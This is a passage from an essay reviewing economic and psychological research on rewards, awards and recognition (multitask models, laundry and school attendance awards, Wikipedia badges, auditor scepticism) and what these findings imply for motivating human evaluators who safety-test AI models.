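These explanations concern promised rewards. A reward that the employer was free not to give can be good news to an employee who may not have known how to judge her own work. An unprompted thank-you from someone who had read Dana's logs would be evidence that her null result came from a good search. Experiments support only a weaker version of this. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, points out that surprise rewards did no harm in the 1999 meta-analysis by Deci and his colleagues, but they didn't increase motivation either. That may be because experimenters usually hand out such rewards at random, so recipients learn nothing about their work.

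In the model, employers offer the largest bonuses to people who would otherwise be least likely to do the work. A simple comparison across real jobs could therefore show less effort where bonuses are high, even if every bonus raises effort.

### When good work could be for the money

The assumption that the employer knows more makes little sense for voting or giving blood, where people know perfectly well what they are being asked to do. In a second model, Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), replaced it with a concern for reputation. A person who does an amount *e* of good work gets

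(*v* + *my*)*e* − (cost of effort) + *x* × (reputation for caring − reputation for greed).

Here *v* is how much she cares about the cause, *m* is how much she values money, *y* is the payment per unit of work, and *x* is how visible the work is. Other people can see *e*, but not *v* or *m*. Hard work is a sign that she cares if she isn't paid for it, but if she is, it might only be a sign that she likes money.

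Bénabou and Tirole work out how far a payment blurs the picture. If caring and greed are unrelated, and everyone is equally concerned about reputation, observers who try to judge how much someone cares give her effort a weight of

1 / (1 + *s*²*y*²),

where *s* is how much people differ in *m* relative to how much they differ in *v*. If they differ equally in both, the weight is 1 with no payment, one half when *y* is 1, and one fifth when *y* is 2.

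With made-up numbers, the model gives an average effort of 4 + *y* + 4/(1 + *y*²), where *y* is the payment. The 4 comes from caring about the cause, the *y* from the money, and the last term from reputation. Unpaid people then put in 8 units of effort. A payment of 1 lowers that to 7 and a payment of 2 to 6.8, but a payment of 4 raises it to 8.2. A small payment weakens the reputational motive more than it strengthens the financial one, while a large payment makes up for the loss. What counts as small depends on how much people value their time, because around that value, taking part starts to look like a way to make money rather than a sacrifice.

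The economists' best example is a blood-donation study by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson with 238 people. Without payment, 52% of the women and 28% of the men were willing to join a donor programme. An offer of about $7 cut the women's figure to 30%, while the men's rose to 37%, which was not a statistically significant change. When people could pass the money on to a cancer charity, the women's figure returned to 53%. The model fits these results if women care more than men about appearing compassionate. Bénabou and Tirole consider this plausible, but Mellström and Johannesson did not test it.

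Rewards can backfire even without an audience. People forget how they felt about a task more easily than they forget having done it, so they also judge themselves by what they did, and a payment makes that judgement less clear too. This version of the model resembles the overjustification effect.

An experiment called Click for Charity, published in 2009, tested the prediction about reputation. In it, 161 Princeton students could spend up to five minutes pressing two keys in turn, and each pair of presses earned a little money for a charity. Some worked in private. Others knew they would have to tell the room afterwards which charity they had worked for, how much they had raised and whether they had earned anything themselves. Within each group, some also earned money for themselves on the same scale as the donation.

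Among students working for the Red Cross, which most people on campus approved of, the average numbers of pairs were:

| | No payment to the student | Payment to the student |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 517 | 737 |
| Public | 900 | 814 |

Without payment, an audience raised effort a great deal. Payment raised effort in private but not in public, where effort fell by a small, statistically insignificant amount. Other students with strong financial incentives averaged 1,290 key pairs, so a limit on how fast students could press keys does not explain why payment failed to raise effort in public. Students working for the National Rifle Association, which most of the campus disliked, pressed far fewer keys, so students were not just showing off their speed to the audience.

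These results are consistent with the idea that payment spoils the reputation people gain from good work. However, they show only that payment stopped helping in public, not that it did harm, and each of the eight conditions had only about twenty students. A similar trial on exercise bikes at MIT had a weaker result in the same direction, but it did not assign payment at random. The students also had to announce their earnings, whereas Dana's bonus cannot change what her colleagues think of her if they never learn about it.

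A company can also publicise good work without paying for it. In the model this helps, but each increase in publicity adds less than the one before. Some people care more about their reputation than others, so more publicity makes observers more likely to suspect that hard workers want applause. In a case that Bénabou and Tirole solve, the benefit eventually grows with the cube root of publicity, so an audience eight times as large only doubles the benefit.

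Publicity also works only when observers can see what someone did, and a null result shows little of the care behind it. Bénabou and Tirole show that when good deeds often go unnoticed, people who do nothing suffer less stigma, because observers can't tell them apart from people whose good deeds went unseen. Tom's short report escapes stigma for the same reason.

### A job with a part that nobody can measure

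Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may drill their pupils in basic skills and neglect curiosity or writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) use this example in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* to introduce the standard model of effort substitution. They also cite a South Carolina teacher who gave her pupils test answers in 1989 to improve her own rating.

In their model, an employee divides her attention among several tasks. The strain of the work depends on her total attention, so giving more to one task makes it harder to attend to the others. The employer pays a fixed wage plus an amount for each unit of measured performance, but the measurements contain errors and the employee dislikes risk. Unlike in most earlier models, she enjoys working up to a point, so she will do some work for a fixed wage and, up to that point, is willing to let the employer decide which tasks she works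 on.

For a job with one measurable task and one that nobody can measure, the best bonus rate is

(*B*₁ − *s* × *B*₂) / (1 + *R*).

*B*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. *s* is the amount of unmeasured work the employee gives up for each extra unit of measured work, and *R* reflects the risk that measurement errors create for her. If the neglected work is valuable enough, the best bonus is zero or even negative, however accurately the employer can measure the rest. But *s* would be negative if hunting for obvious flaws gave Dana ideas about where to look for obscure ones, and a bonus for findings would then help with both.

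In the most extreme case, the measured work is worthless without the unmeasured work and the employee can switch freely between them. Any bonus then draws all her attention to the measured work, so the employer does best to pay a fixed wage. Safety testing is a less extreme case, because a report that covers only the obvious risks still has some value. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only in the first. A developer could do this by having some people hunt for flaws and others check coverage.

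### Forty hours of testing

An invented example puts numbers on the difference between effort substitution and crowding out. An evaluator has 40 hours to divide between two kinds of work. She spends *h* hours looking for easy, visible findings and the other 40 − *h* hours on areas that nobody has tested. She chooses *h* to make

*a*√*h* + *b*√(40 − *h*)

as large as possible. The numbers *a* and *b* are how much she cares about each kind of work, for whatever reason. The square roots mean that her tenth hour on something adds less than her first. She does best when the last hour of each kind is worth the same to her, which happens when

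*h* / (40 − *h*) = (*a*/*b*)².

If *a* and *b* are both 1, she spends 20 hours on each. Her company then introduces an award for findings.

| What the award does | Hours during the award (visible / untested) | Hours after it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Raises *a* to 2 while it lasts | 32 / 8 | 20 / 20 |
| Lowers *b* to 0.5 for good | 32 / 8 | 32 / 8 |
| Does both | 38 / 2 | 32 / 8 |

The first row is effort substitution and the second is crowding out. During the award, her hours are 32 and 8 in both cases, so a manager could tell the two effects apart only after the award ended. Real awards may well have both effects at once, and *Motivational Spillovers from Awards* examines this possibility at a laundry plant.

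Total effort may also help tell the two evaluators apart. With these numbers, the first gets more out of her week than she did before the award, and the second gets less. If they could choose their hours, the first would be more willing to stay late and the second more willing to go home early. If the award weakened an evaluator's interest in everything, only her total effort could show it, because she would still divide her time 20/20 if *a* and *b* both fell to 0.5.

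### What happens when a reward ends

People may also work differently after a reward ends for reasons unrelated to either explanation, such as wanting a rest. In the experiments in *The dynamic effect of incentives on postreward task engagement* (2017), people did less of a task immediately after an incentive ended, but then returned to their original level or exceeded it. The paper attributes the dip to wanting a break, partly because the dip was smaller when the task was easier. A company that checked its evaluators' work in the first week after an award could mistake tiredness for lost interest.

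Another explanation is resentment. In her interview with Madrian in *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*, the economist Constança Esteves-Sorenson describes a field experiment in which volunteers tasted and rated cookies. Some received 75 cents a cookie in the first session and learned at the start of the second that the payments had stopped. While they were paid, they rated 62% more cookies than unpaid volunteers. Afterwards they still rated slightly more, and faster, but their evaluations showed signs of having become sloppier. She interprets this as lost morale or retaliation.

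The most worrying outcome for safety testing would be evaluators doing as much testing as before but doing it less well, and a manager could easily blame this on crowding out. A company could reduce the problem by announcing at the start when the reward will end. In the experiment, one group knew in advance when the pay would stop, and pay did not harm its performance either.

In *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, Esteves-Sorenson and Broce also reviewed more than 100 earlier tests, none of which reported time spent, output and productivity together. Someone who solves the same number of puzzles in less time seems less interested if researchers measure time spent, but more productive if they measure puzzles solved per hour. This may explain some of the disagreement in the older research.

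Other evidence does point to crowding out. Benndorf, Rau and Sölch (2019) paid people a piece rate, meaning a set amount for each unit of work, and then switched them to a single payment. Performance dropped significantly, mainly because some of the men cut their effort sharply. Men who had never worked for a piece rate did not show this drop. Unlike the volunteers in the cookie experiment, these workers still received money after the change, but they too may have resented the new terms.

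Even a well-timed comparison cannot identify every kind of crowding out. In the 2006 model, a payment weakens the motive to look good only while it makes it harder for other people to infer why someone does good work. Once the payment ends, good work again signals that the person cares, so effort should recover, as it does after effort substitution. A company could distinguish the two effects by keeping the award but making it private. The harm to reputation should then disappear, but an evaluator who wants the money would still spend 32 hours on visible findings.

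### Public recognition instead of money

Replacing a cash bonus with a trophy would make no difference in the multitask model if evaluators wanted the trophy as much as the cash. Either would raise *a* to 2 and leave 8 hours for untested areas. The reward in the 2003 model could also be praise rather than money, and its effect depends on whether the employer promises it beforehand or gives it freely afterwards. Only the 2006 model treats money and recognition differently. Public praise strengthens the motive to look good, while a payment that everyone knows about weakens it. A large cash prize presented at a company meeting would combine the two, and might achieve less than praise alone or the same money paid privately.

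Psychologists would agree with much of this, and Bénabou and Tirole present their 2003 model as consistent with Deci's work. But the two theories make different predictions if a developer announces that it drew lots to decide which teams can earn a bonus. Evaluators then learn nothing about the task from the offer, so the 2003 model predicts no lasting harm to their motivation. Cognitive evaluation theory still predicts some, because a bonus can feel controlling however the company chose the teams.

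Economists and psychologists also disagree about the effect of a reward's size. In the 2006 model, small payments backfire, but large ones overcome the harm. On the psychologists' account, a larger payment should, if anything, feel more controlling. Gneezy and Rustichini found that paying people for correct answers to IQ questions lowered their scores unless the rate was high enough. This supports the economists' account of performance while a reward is offered, but the psychologists' main claim is about interest afterwards.

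The multitask model does not fit some of the psychologists' evidence. Bénabou and Tirole point out that it cannot explain why people say they find a task less interesting after being paid for it. It also does not explain why rewards for wearing a seat belt, which takes no effort away from anything else, led to worse compliance in the long run.

It does show a risk of praise that the experiments on interest were not designed to detect. Suppose a manager often tells Dana, sincerely and without pressure, how clever her attacks are, and she comes to enjoy inventing them twice as much. This is crowding in, and it may well last. But with *a* at 2 and *b* still at 1, she spends 32 hours a week on clever attacks and cuts her time in untested areas from 20 hours to 8.

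## What happens when employers give awards and public praise?

A laundry company in the American Midwest gave Timothy Gubler, Ian Larkin and Lamar Pierce a chance to see, in a real workplace, whether an award for one part of a job can harm the rest of it. Managers at one of its five plants wanted to reduce absence and lateness. According to Roberto (2013), in *The dark side of employee awards*, they publicly recognised every employee who had gone a month without an unexcused absence or late arrival, and entered those employees in a draw for a $75 gift card. The other four plants had no such award, so the researchers could use them for comparison.

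### Punctual workers who slowed down

*Motivational Spillovers from Awards* found that the award improved the attendance of employees who had often been late, but they did not form a lasting habit. Employees also learned to exploit the eligibility rules. For example, someone who was running late could call in sick instead and stay eligible.

Employees who had already been reliable responded worse. When they came in late at the start of a month and so lost their chance at that month's award, they became less punctual. Employees with above-average attendance before the award also became 8% less efficient at daily laundry tasks, which the award did not cover.

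Effort substitution cannot easily explain that loss. These employees were already coming to work on time, so they could win without taking effort away from the laundry. Gubler, Larkin and Pierce think these employees felt unfairly treated, because they had been punctual without any reward and the company then began to honour people for a single month of it. This differs from Deci's explanation, in which a reward feels controlling, and from Bénabou and Tirole's, in which a bonus is bad news about the task. A company that started giving awards for complete test reports could cause the same resentment in Dana, who had been writing them for years.

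The periods of ineligibility are useful evidence because they show what people did when the award existed but they could not win it. An employer can use such periods to check whether an award has crowded out people's own motivation, without ending the scheme. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be a routine retest that is not eligible for a prize.

The study has two weaknesses. The plant with the award was not chosen at random, and something else may have changed there in the same months. *The Dirty Laundry of Employee Award Programs* (Larkin, 2013), an earlier version of the research, calls the setting quasi-experimental. The researchers also conclude that even purely symbolic awards can have these harmful effects, but this award offered a chance at $75, so the resentment may have been partly about the money.

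### What people conclude about normal behaviour

Senior executives ended the laundry award after just under a year because they felt it rewarded behaviour they should be able to expect. Employees could have inferred from a prize for punctuality that most people were late and that the company had got used to it.

Robinson, Gallus and colleagues found signs of this reasoning in an experiment with 15,329 pupils in 14 Californian school districts, reported in *The demotivating effect (and unintended message) of awards*. The pupils were in grades 6 to 12, and all had perfect attendance in at least one month of autumn 2015. In late January 2016, the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group received a letter at home with a surprise certificate for a past month of perfect attendance. Another received a letter promising a certificate for perfect attendance in February. The third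 received nothing. Pupils in the first two groups were also told in their letters that the school authorities would not offer the award again that year.

In February, the pupils with the surprise certificate missed 8.3% more school than the comparison group, which had received nothing. Promising an award made no difference on average that month, although it seemed to help the youngest pupils. In March, when nobody could win anything, the pupils who had been promised an award missed 8.9% more school than the comparison group. By then the harm from the surprise certificate was no longer statistically significant.

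The effects are small. The surprise certificate led to about one extra day of absence for every 17 pupils. But the researchers had predicted that both awards would help, and they point out that the best attendance programmes reduce absence by only 6% to 15%. In their survey of 307 educators, only 2% of teachers and 2% of district leaders expected a surprise award to increase absence.

Robinson and colleagues also studied how pupils might have interpreted the letters. They asked 311 young adults to imagine being in tenth grade and receiving either one of the letters or none. Of those who imagined a surprise certificate, 93% thought they had missed less school than their classmates, compared with 65% for the promise and 38% for no letter. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly the school had expected them to attend as much as they did. The average was 5.8 without a letter, 5.3 with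 the promise and 4.6 with the surprise certificate.

A pupil who thinks she has done more than the school expected may feel entitled to a day off. Adults in the survey did conclude from an imaginary letter that they had exceeded expectations, but their answers cannot show that real pupils stayed at home for this reason. The pattern of absences gives this explanation some support, because the surprise certificate did the most harm among pupils with poor grades, who had more to learn from praise and probably wanted less to be at school. However, the researchers had grades for only 42% of the pupils, and they had not planned this comparison or the one for March in advance.

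The surprise awards in the children's drawing experiment did no harm, unlike these certificates. The Californian pupils probably learned from their certificates that they had done well, as Bénabou and Tirole's 2003 model allows. But someone who finds a duty tiresome can take good news about her performance as a reason to do less.

Much of an evaluator's work is tiresome too. Suppose Dana receives an unexpected award for listing the languages she did not test. She may be pleased, but she and her colleagues may also conclude that most reports omit this information and that the company does not mind. The next time she is close to a deadline, she may leave the list out herself.

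Attendance awards sometimes work. Robinson and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which personal recognition significantly reduced absence at a manufacturing plant, and an experiment with 302 students in which the promise of a symbolic award raised attendance at tutoring by 42.5%. Tutoring outside school is voluntary, so students would have had less reason to think they had exceeded a requirement.

### The colleagues who got no card

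People who do not receive an award also learn something from it. Bradler, Dur and colleagues (2013), in *Employee Recognition and Performance*, studied both recipients and non-recipients by hiring 363 people, mostly students, to type survey answers into a database for three hours. The workers sat in groups of up to eight and did not know that they were in an experiment. They received their full 25 euros in advance and had internet access and no supervisor in the room, so they could easily have done very little.

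After two hours, a research assistant came in to say that the computers were working properly. In some groups she also handed out thank-you cards signed by the head of the research institute. Depending on the group, the cards went to everyone, to the three people who had entered the most data, or to the one person who had entered the most. She explained that the head had not had time to sign more. The researchers then compared the output of 340 workers in the final hour.

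Giving cards to the best three workers raised the group's output by 7.2%. Giving a card to only the best worker, or cards to everybody, raised it by a little over 5%, though the effect of giving cards to everybody was only weakly significant. The differences between the three schemes could be due to chance.

Most of the improvement came from workers who did not get a card. When the best three got cards, the others typed 11.2% more correct entries per minute than comparable workers in groups without cards. The recipients' improvement was small and statistically insignificant. When only one worker got a card, the others again sped up and the recipient did not.

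Bradler and colleagues explain this by a wish to conform. In their model, *y* is the group's norm for hard work, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a worker who puts in effort *e* gets

*ye* − *e*²/2.

She does best when her effort equals *y*, but she does not know what *y* is. She has only a private impression, which is either high or low, and the higher the norm, the more likely it is to be high. Then three of the eight workers receive cards for the most output, and everyone revises their estimate:

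| Her first impression of the norm | Her estimate before the cards | After getting a card | After getting no card |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Low | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

A worker who tried hard and got no card learns that at least three other people tried hard too, so she raises her estimate of how hard her coworkers are working and works harder herself. A worker who got a card while taking it easy slows down, because she learns that most of the others must have been taking it easy as well.

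The model correctly predicts that people without cards will speed up, but it also predicts that recipients will slow down, and they did not slow down significantly. It also cannot explain why cards for everybody helped, since nobody could learn from them who had worked hardest. The researchers therefore add a second motive, that workers repay a kindness. Because the two motives pull recipients in opposite directions, the theory could fit a wide range of results, so its fit to these results is only modest support for it.

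It seems unlikely that people without cards were instead hoping to win one later, because the assistant had said there were no more, and in a companion experiment the same team found no effect from announcing cards in advance. Bradler and colleagues also describe a laboratory study by Susanne Neckermann and Xiaolan Yang in which just naming the three best performers affected everyone else about as much as thanking those three or paying them a bonus. The information about rank seems to have mattered more than the reward.

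In another experiment with the same set-up, recipients did improve when the card came with money, which counts against a simple reading of the economists' warning that payment spoils recognition. But these workers did not know about the money in advance, so their colleagues had no reason to suspect they had worked for it.

The results for scarce cards call for some caution. The researchers held those sessions after most of the others to keep word of them from spreading, and the later groups included more students from Mannheim. The results were similar after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for differences they had not recorded.

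If evaluators respond as the typists did, public praise could have its largest effect on the people it leaves out. The institute benefited from this effect on typists because it wanted more correct entries. But suppose an AI developer praises the three evaluators who found the most flaws. Tom might start to search properly. A careful evaluator whose model happened to have few flaws would also learn that she had found fewer than the norm, and the easiest way to catch up would be to look where flaws are plentiful.

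### Recognition as a welcome

Gallus (2016), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested whether a small award would persuade more new Wikipedia editors to stay. Other editors often delete newcomers' work or criticise it harshly, and many newcomers soon leave. Wikipedia's editors are unpaid and mostly write under pseudonyms, so an award brings them neither money nor promotion.

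Every month for eleven months, Jana Gallus identified about 3,000 people who had just made their first edit to an article on German-language Wikipedia. She removed vandals, advertisers and people who had barely taken part, which left about 370, and randomly chose 150 of them to receive an award. Each winner received a digital badge called "Edelweiss with Star" and a place on a public list, and the award carried the names of respected senior editors. The final comparison covered 1,617 winners and 2,390 other newcomers.

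In the month after the award, 42% of the winners edited something, compared with 35% of the others. For edits to articles alone, the figures were 36% and 32%. The winners were still more likely to be active in each of the next four quarters. They were also more likely to take on tedious coordination work behind the scenes, whereas the laundry's reliable employees did worse at tasks the award didn't cover.

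Like the certificates in California, the badge was a surprise and rewarded something people had already done. But pupils know they have to go to school, while a newcomer to Wikipedia has no quota to exceed and may doubt that anybody wants her contributions. Gallus suggests that the badge helped newcomers see themselves as members of the community, and that they may also have valued the status. A new evaluator who found nothing on her first assignment may have similar doubts, so early recognition for a careful search could matter more to her than to Dana.

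Gallus deliberately designed the experiment so that it did not measure how people react to feeling passed over. She needed the other newcomers not to know that they had missed out, so she did not award the higher levels of the badge, with two or three stars, at random. Someone who had won the lowest level and was hoping for the next might have lost heart. When a company hands out awards at a staff meeting, the rest of the staff know they did not receive one. The hope of more stars may also have kept some of the winners editing.

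Some NASA staff also doubted whether their contributions to an internal website, NASA@WORK, would be welcome. Staff can post a problem on the site and anyone in the agency can suggest a solution, but few people used it. Gallus, Jung and Lakhani (2019), in *Recognition Incentives for Internal Crowdsourcing*, interviewed 53 staff to find out why, and many feared that their supervisors would disapprove. Staff had to record their hours against approved job codes, and there was no code for time spent on the site. "We're slaves to charge codes here," one contractor said. Another person said a supervisor had disciplined someone for spending too much time on the site.

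The researchers then sent one of four emails to 7,455 people with accounts. All four invited them back to the site, and three also promised some form of recognition to those who contributed. They counted how many people logged in within a week:

| Recognition on offer | Logged in |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7% |
| An official letter to the contributor's managers | 5.3% |
| A pin and a letter of appreciation to show to colleagues | 4.9% |
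| A place on an online wall of fame, and mentions in a bulletin and tweets | 3.4% |

Only the letter to managers had a statistically significant effect. It raised the odds of logging in by about 45%, which in a group of nearly 1,900 people meant only 28 more log-ins than in the group without an offer. Gallus and colleagues attribute the increase to attention from managers and to reassurance that the work was legitimate. They do not show that recognition from managers works better than recognition from colleagues, because the pin's estimated effect was almost as large, though less certain.

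The interviews suggest why the letter's effect varied. An administrative worker, who seldom got the pins and patches that project teams receive, was excited by the idea. An engineer thought it would look bad if someone's proudest achievement was a pin from the website. Contractors, who tend to have lower status at NASA than employees, also seemed to respond more strongly to the letter, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

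The team also sent other staff a message about how the site served NASA's mission, but left those results out of the paper as beyond its scope. The comparison would have helped here, since many evaluators may care more about the purpose of their work than about a letter.

The NASA study suggests that recognition could help an evaluator without changing how much she cares. On her seventh day, Dana may want to build the mock hospital network but fear that her manager will think she wasted two days. If the company has publicly thanked somebody for a long search that found nothing, she has less to fear. The study supports this only indirectly, since it measured log-ins and not whether anyone contributed a solution.

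### From typing to skilled work

A symbolic prize can sometimes lead people to enter more data. Kosfeld and Neckermann (2011), in *Getting more work for nothing*, hired students for a database project with an international charity and offered some of them a congratulatory card for the best performance. Those students did about 12% more than students who weren't offered one. Bradler's team found no such effect when it announced its cards, although the work was similar. Students may value thanks from a charity more than thanks from a research institute, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

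Recognition may also do less for people who already believe in their work. Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2017) varied how meaningful a job seemed to the people doing it and offered some of them money or recognition. People worked harder when the job seemed meaningful. Money helped equally whether or not the job seemed meaningful, but recognition had a smaller effect when it did.

The researchers suggest that meaning and recognition may motivate people in the same way, perhaps because both show that the work matters. If so, an evaluator who is already convinced that her tests protect people may gain little from an award. This does not mean the award would harm her motivation, since recognition still adds two units in the example with twelve units.

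In the field experiment closest to an evaluator's working life, Neckermann and Siemroth studied a large technology company's scheme for collecting employees' ideas about products and processes. The company randomly assigned 19 teams either to receive rewards for ideas it approved or to carry on as before. Rewards substantially improved the quality of the ideas. More people took part, but each submitted fewer ideas, so the total number did not change. Participation remained broader after the rewards ended, and the researchers found no evidence of crowding out.

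This is the opposite of what happened to the schoolchildren once they could no longer win a certificate. The approval rule probably helped. An employee who submitted ten careless ideas gained nothing if the company rejected them all, whereas a laundry worker could satisfy the attendance rule by calling in sick. Employees also suggested ideas on top of their ordinary jobs, so they had no reason to think the company was rewarding them for something it had always been entitled to. With only 19 teams, however, a modest loss of motivation could have gone unnoticed.

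Awards do not always damage the work they leave out. Neckermann, Cueni and Frey (2012), in *Awards at Work*, found that winning an award improved people's later performance in a part of the job that did not count towards it. The benefit was much larger after a first award than after later ones, so a developer that honours the same evaluator every quarter may gain less each time.

The laundry rewarded attendance, which its best workers had always maintained without a reward, while the technology company rewarded a contribution that few people had been making. That difference may explain the results better than the difference between manual and skilled work. AI developers expect evaluators to test thoroughly and report honestly, as the laundry expected punctuality, but an original way of attacking a model is more like a good suggestion at the technology company.

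### Output, effort and motivation

The studies also differ in what they measured and for how long:

| Study | What earned recognition | What researchers measured | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Motivational Spillovers from Awards* | A month without unexcused absence or lateness | Punctuality and efficiency | Just under a year of awards |
| Robinson and colleagues | A month of perfect attendance | Days of absence | Two months after the letters |
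| Bradler and colleagues | Entering the most data, except where everyone got a card | Correct entries per minute | One hour after the cards |
| Gallus, at Wikipedia | Useful first edits, with no published standard | Whether people came back | A year after the badge |
| Gallus and colleagues, at NASA | Contributions, with no fixed standard | Whether people logged in | One week after the email |
| Kosfeld and Neckermann | The best performance | Amount of work done | While students could win the card |

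None of these measures captures motivation directly. The Wikipedia experiment comes closest to Deci's free-choice measure, because its volunteers were unpaid and could stop at any time. It also has the advantage of recording something people do in ordinary life.

In the NASA and charity experiments, researchers measured people's behavior only while they could still earn recognition. The results show that recognition can work as an incentive, but not whether people cared less once it was gone. The evidence of lasting harm comes from the laundry and the schools, where researchers also observed people when there was nothing to win. Even there, they had to infer a loss of motivation from lateness and absence, which resentment or a feeling of having done enough could also cause.

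The typists' final hour falls somewhere in between. They expected no more cards, so their extra effort was not an attempt to win one, but an hour is too short to show whether it would have lasted. A typist who speeds up for an afternoon after learning that she is behind may not keep it up for a year.

Several of these studies measured how well people worked as well as how much they did. Bradler and colleagues compared each entry with what most other typists had entered from the same form, and found that only about 1.5% were wrong even before the cards. At the technology company, managers could read an idea and decide whether to approve it. When an evaluator reports that she found nothing, her employer has no answer key to check her work against and no idea to judge.

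## What happens when people are rewarded for finding faults?

Financial auditors check companies' accounts for errors and fraud but often find very little. In *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, an early version of a paper later published in *The Accounting Review*, Joseph Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Rech Schaefer cite research on 160 samples from 51 audits. Nearly 60% of the samples contained no errors, and in 90% the errors totaled at most 0.5% of the recorded amount. About a quarter of the auditors in their own experiment had never found a serious misstatement.

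An auditor who follows up a suspicion may exceed her time budget and annoy the client, and she usually finds an innocent explanation. Her manager then has to decide whether she was careful or wasteful. Dana's manager would face the same decision if Dana found nothing after two days on the mock hospital network.

### Suspicions that lead nowhere

In earlier studies, Brazel and other colleagues found that audit supervisors reliably reward suspicion that uncovers a misstatement and discourage equally reasonable suspicion that doesn't, even when they agree it was appropriate. Asking for approval first doesn't help the auditor. Researchers call this the outcome effect, because supervisors judge the decision by how it turned out. Junior auditors know that their supervisors do this.

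Simple arithmetic shows how much this could discourage an auditor. Let *p* be the chance that a suspicion is right, *G* what she gains in her manager's eyes if it is, and *L* what she loses if it isn't. If she cares only about her appraisal, she will investigate when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

If one suspicion in ten is right, people gain on average from pursuing their suspicions only if the gain from being right is more than nine times the loss from being wrong. If one in fifty is right, it has to be more than 49 times the loss. An AI developer that praised evaluators for finding flaws and complained about days when they found none would also discourage them from pursuing suspicions, and the problem would get worse as models became safer.

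The obvious remedy is to reward people for checking reasonable suspicions that turn out to be unfounded. Brazel and his co-authors call such checking "costly skepticism", and they tested the remedy with 112 auditors from an international accounting firm, who had nearly three years' experience on average. Each auditor read a scenario in which they had checked a fictional client's accounts with extra care, found no error, gone over budget and caused friction with the client. Half the auditors then read that their manager had rated this work "exceeded expectations", and the other half that it had "met expectations", which auditors do not regard as a reward.

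Next, the auditors examined the client's sales. Reported sales had grown by 9%, but other measures, such as the number of customers, had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%. Among auditors without the reward, 35% asked for more work when the fall was smallest and 70% when it was largest. The rewarded auditors asked for more work about equally often whatever the size of the fall, and only 44% did so when it was largest. They recognised the warning sign but were also less willing than the unrewarded auditors to tell their manager about it.

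The researchers think this happened because auditors saw the good appraisal as luck. It had put them ahead of their peers, they did not expect another, and they thought further digging could only endanger their position. Brazel describes this as deciding to "quit while they were ahead" in *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021), a press release from his university, NC State.

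The evidence for this is weaker than the press release suggests. According to the release, rewarded auditors were less likely to act on red flags, but in the early version of the paper the two groups asked for more work about equally often overall. With roughly 18 auditors in each condition, a gap as large as the one between 70% and 44% would arise by chance about one time in ten. The researchers rely mainly on a statistical analysis of the auditors' beliefs. Rewarded auditors thought such appraisals would rank them higher among their colleagues, and auditors who thought so were less likely to investigate. From this, the researchers estimate that if the reward had not changed how auditors saw their standing, 75% of the rewarded group would have asked for more work, rather than 47%. But the researchers could not assign that belief at random, so something else about these auditors may have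 made them less suspicious.

Unusually, the experiment also measured motivation. The auditors rated how motivated they had been to be sceptical, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the reward made no significant difference to their ratings. If the reward did harm, it seems to have given auditors something to lose rather than crowded out their motivation. But self-ratings can miss a loss of motivation, as they did in the experiments on paid puzzles.

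A second experiment compared 36 professional auditors with 52 accounting graduate students. The professionals reacted to the reward like the auditors in the first experiment, but the reward made the students more likely to follow up red flags. Brazel concludes that auditors learn their caution at work. In a third experiment, with 71 accounting students, half read that their supervisor consistently supported costly scepticism, which produced a larger increase in scepticism.

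Students have no experience of supervisors who punish fruitless searches, so they may trust such a promise more readily than a working auditor would. But the auditors in the first experiment provide some encouraging evidence. Those whose real supervisors had rewarded scepticism that found nothing said they were more motivated to be sceptical. Rewards for suspicions that proved right were not linked to the same benefit. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that if Dana's company praises her only when she finds something, she may learn little about whether it values careful searching.

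Brazel and his co-authors also asked 127 audit supervisors to appraise an imaginary subordinate whose suspicion had been reasonable but turned out to be wrong. Supervisors gave better appraisals if they believed their own superiors would reward them for the subordinate's scepticism. A manager of evaluators may likewise find it hard to praise a search that found nothing if her own boss judges work by the number of flaws found.

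Financial auditing probably has more in common with AI evaluation than the other jobs considered here. Both involve deadlines, rare faults and unwelcome findings. But the auditors in these experiments were responding to a written case that already contained the warning sign. An AI evaluator usually has to produce the warning sign herself, so she can avoid trouble by not trying a difficult attack.

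### Reminding auditors why they like their work

In an experiment reported in *How Does Intrinsic Motivation Improve Auditor Judgment in Complex Audit Tasks?*, Kadous and Zhou (2019) prompted some auditors to think about their intrinsic motivation for the job, to try to bring out a motivation they already had. *It Goes Without Saying* (2019), another study of auditors, describes one way to do this: have them review and rank a list of the intrinsic rewards of their work.

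Kadous and Zhou found that auditors who were prompted to think about their existing motivation considered a wider range of information, thought about it more deeply and asked for more relevant evidence. These auditors were also better at spotting a biased estimate in the accounts. This is some of the most useful evidence for AI evaluation because the study measured the quality of the search. Dana, like the auditors, has to decide how widely to look and what further evidence would settle a doubt. But reminding people of their motivation for one task may be quite different from increasing it for months.

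Auditors often have incentives to reach a particular conclusion, such as one that pleases the client. Zhou's doctoral dissertation, *Counteracting the Directional Influence of Incentives on Auditor Judgment*, found that reminding auditors of their intrinsic motivation reduced the influence of such incentives, while holding them accountable to professional standards had no detectable effect. An evaluator whose bonus depends on an on-time release would face a similar incentive, and a written testing standard might not be enough to counter it.

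Motivation may also affect what auditors do after they find a problem. In an experiment and a survey, *It Goes Without Saying* found that more intrinsically motivated auditors were more willing to raise significant issues with the leaders of their audit. If the same is true of evaluators, a reward that crowded out their interest could make them less likely to look for flaws and to report them. However, the auditors' interest may not have caused their willingness to speak up, since people who enjoy their job may also have more approachable bosses.

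### Rewards for good news

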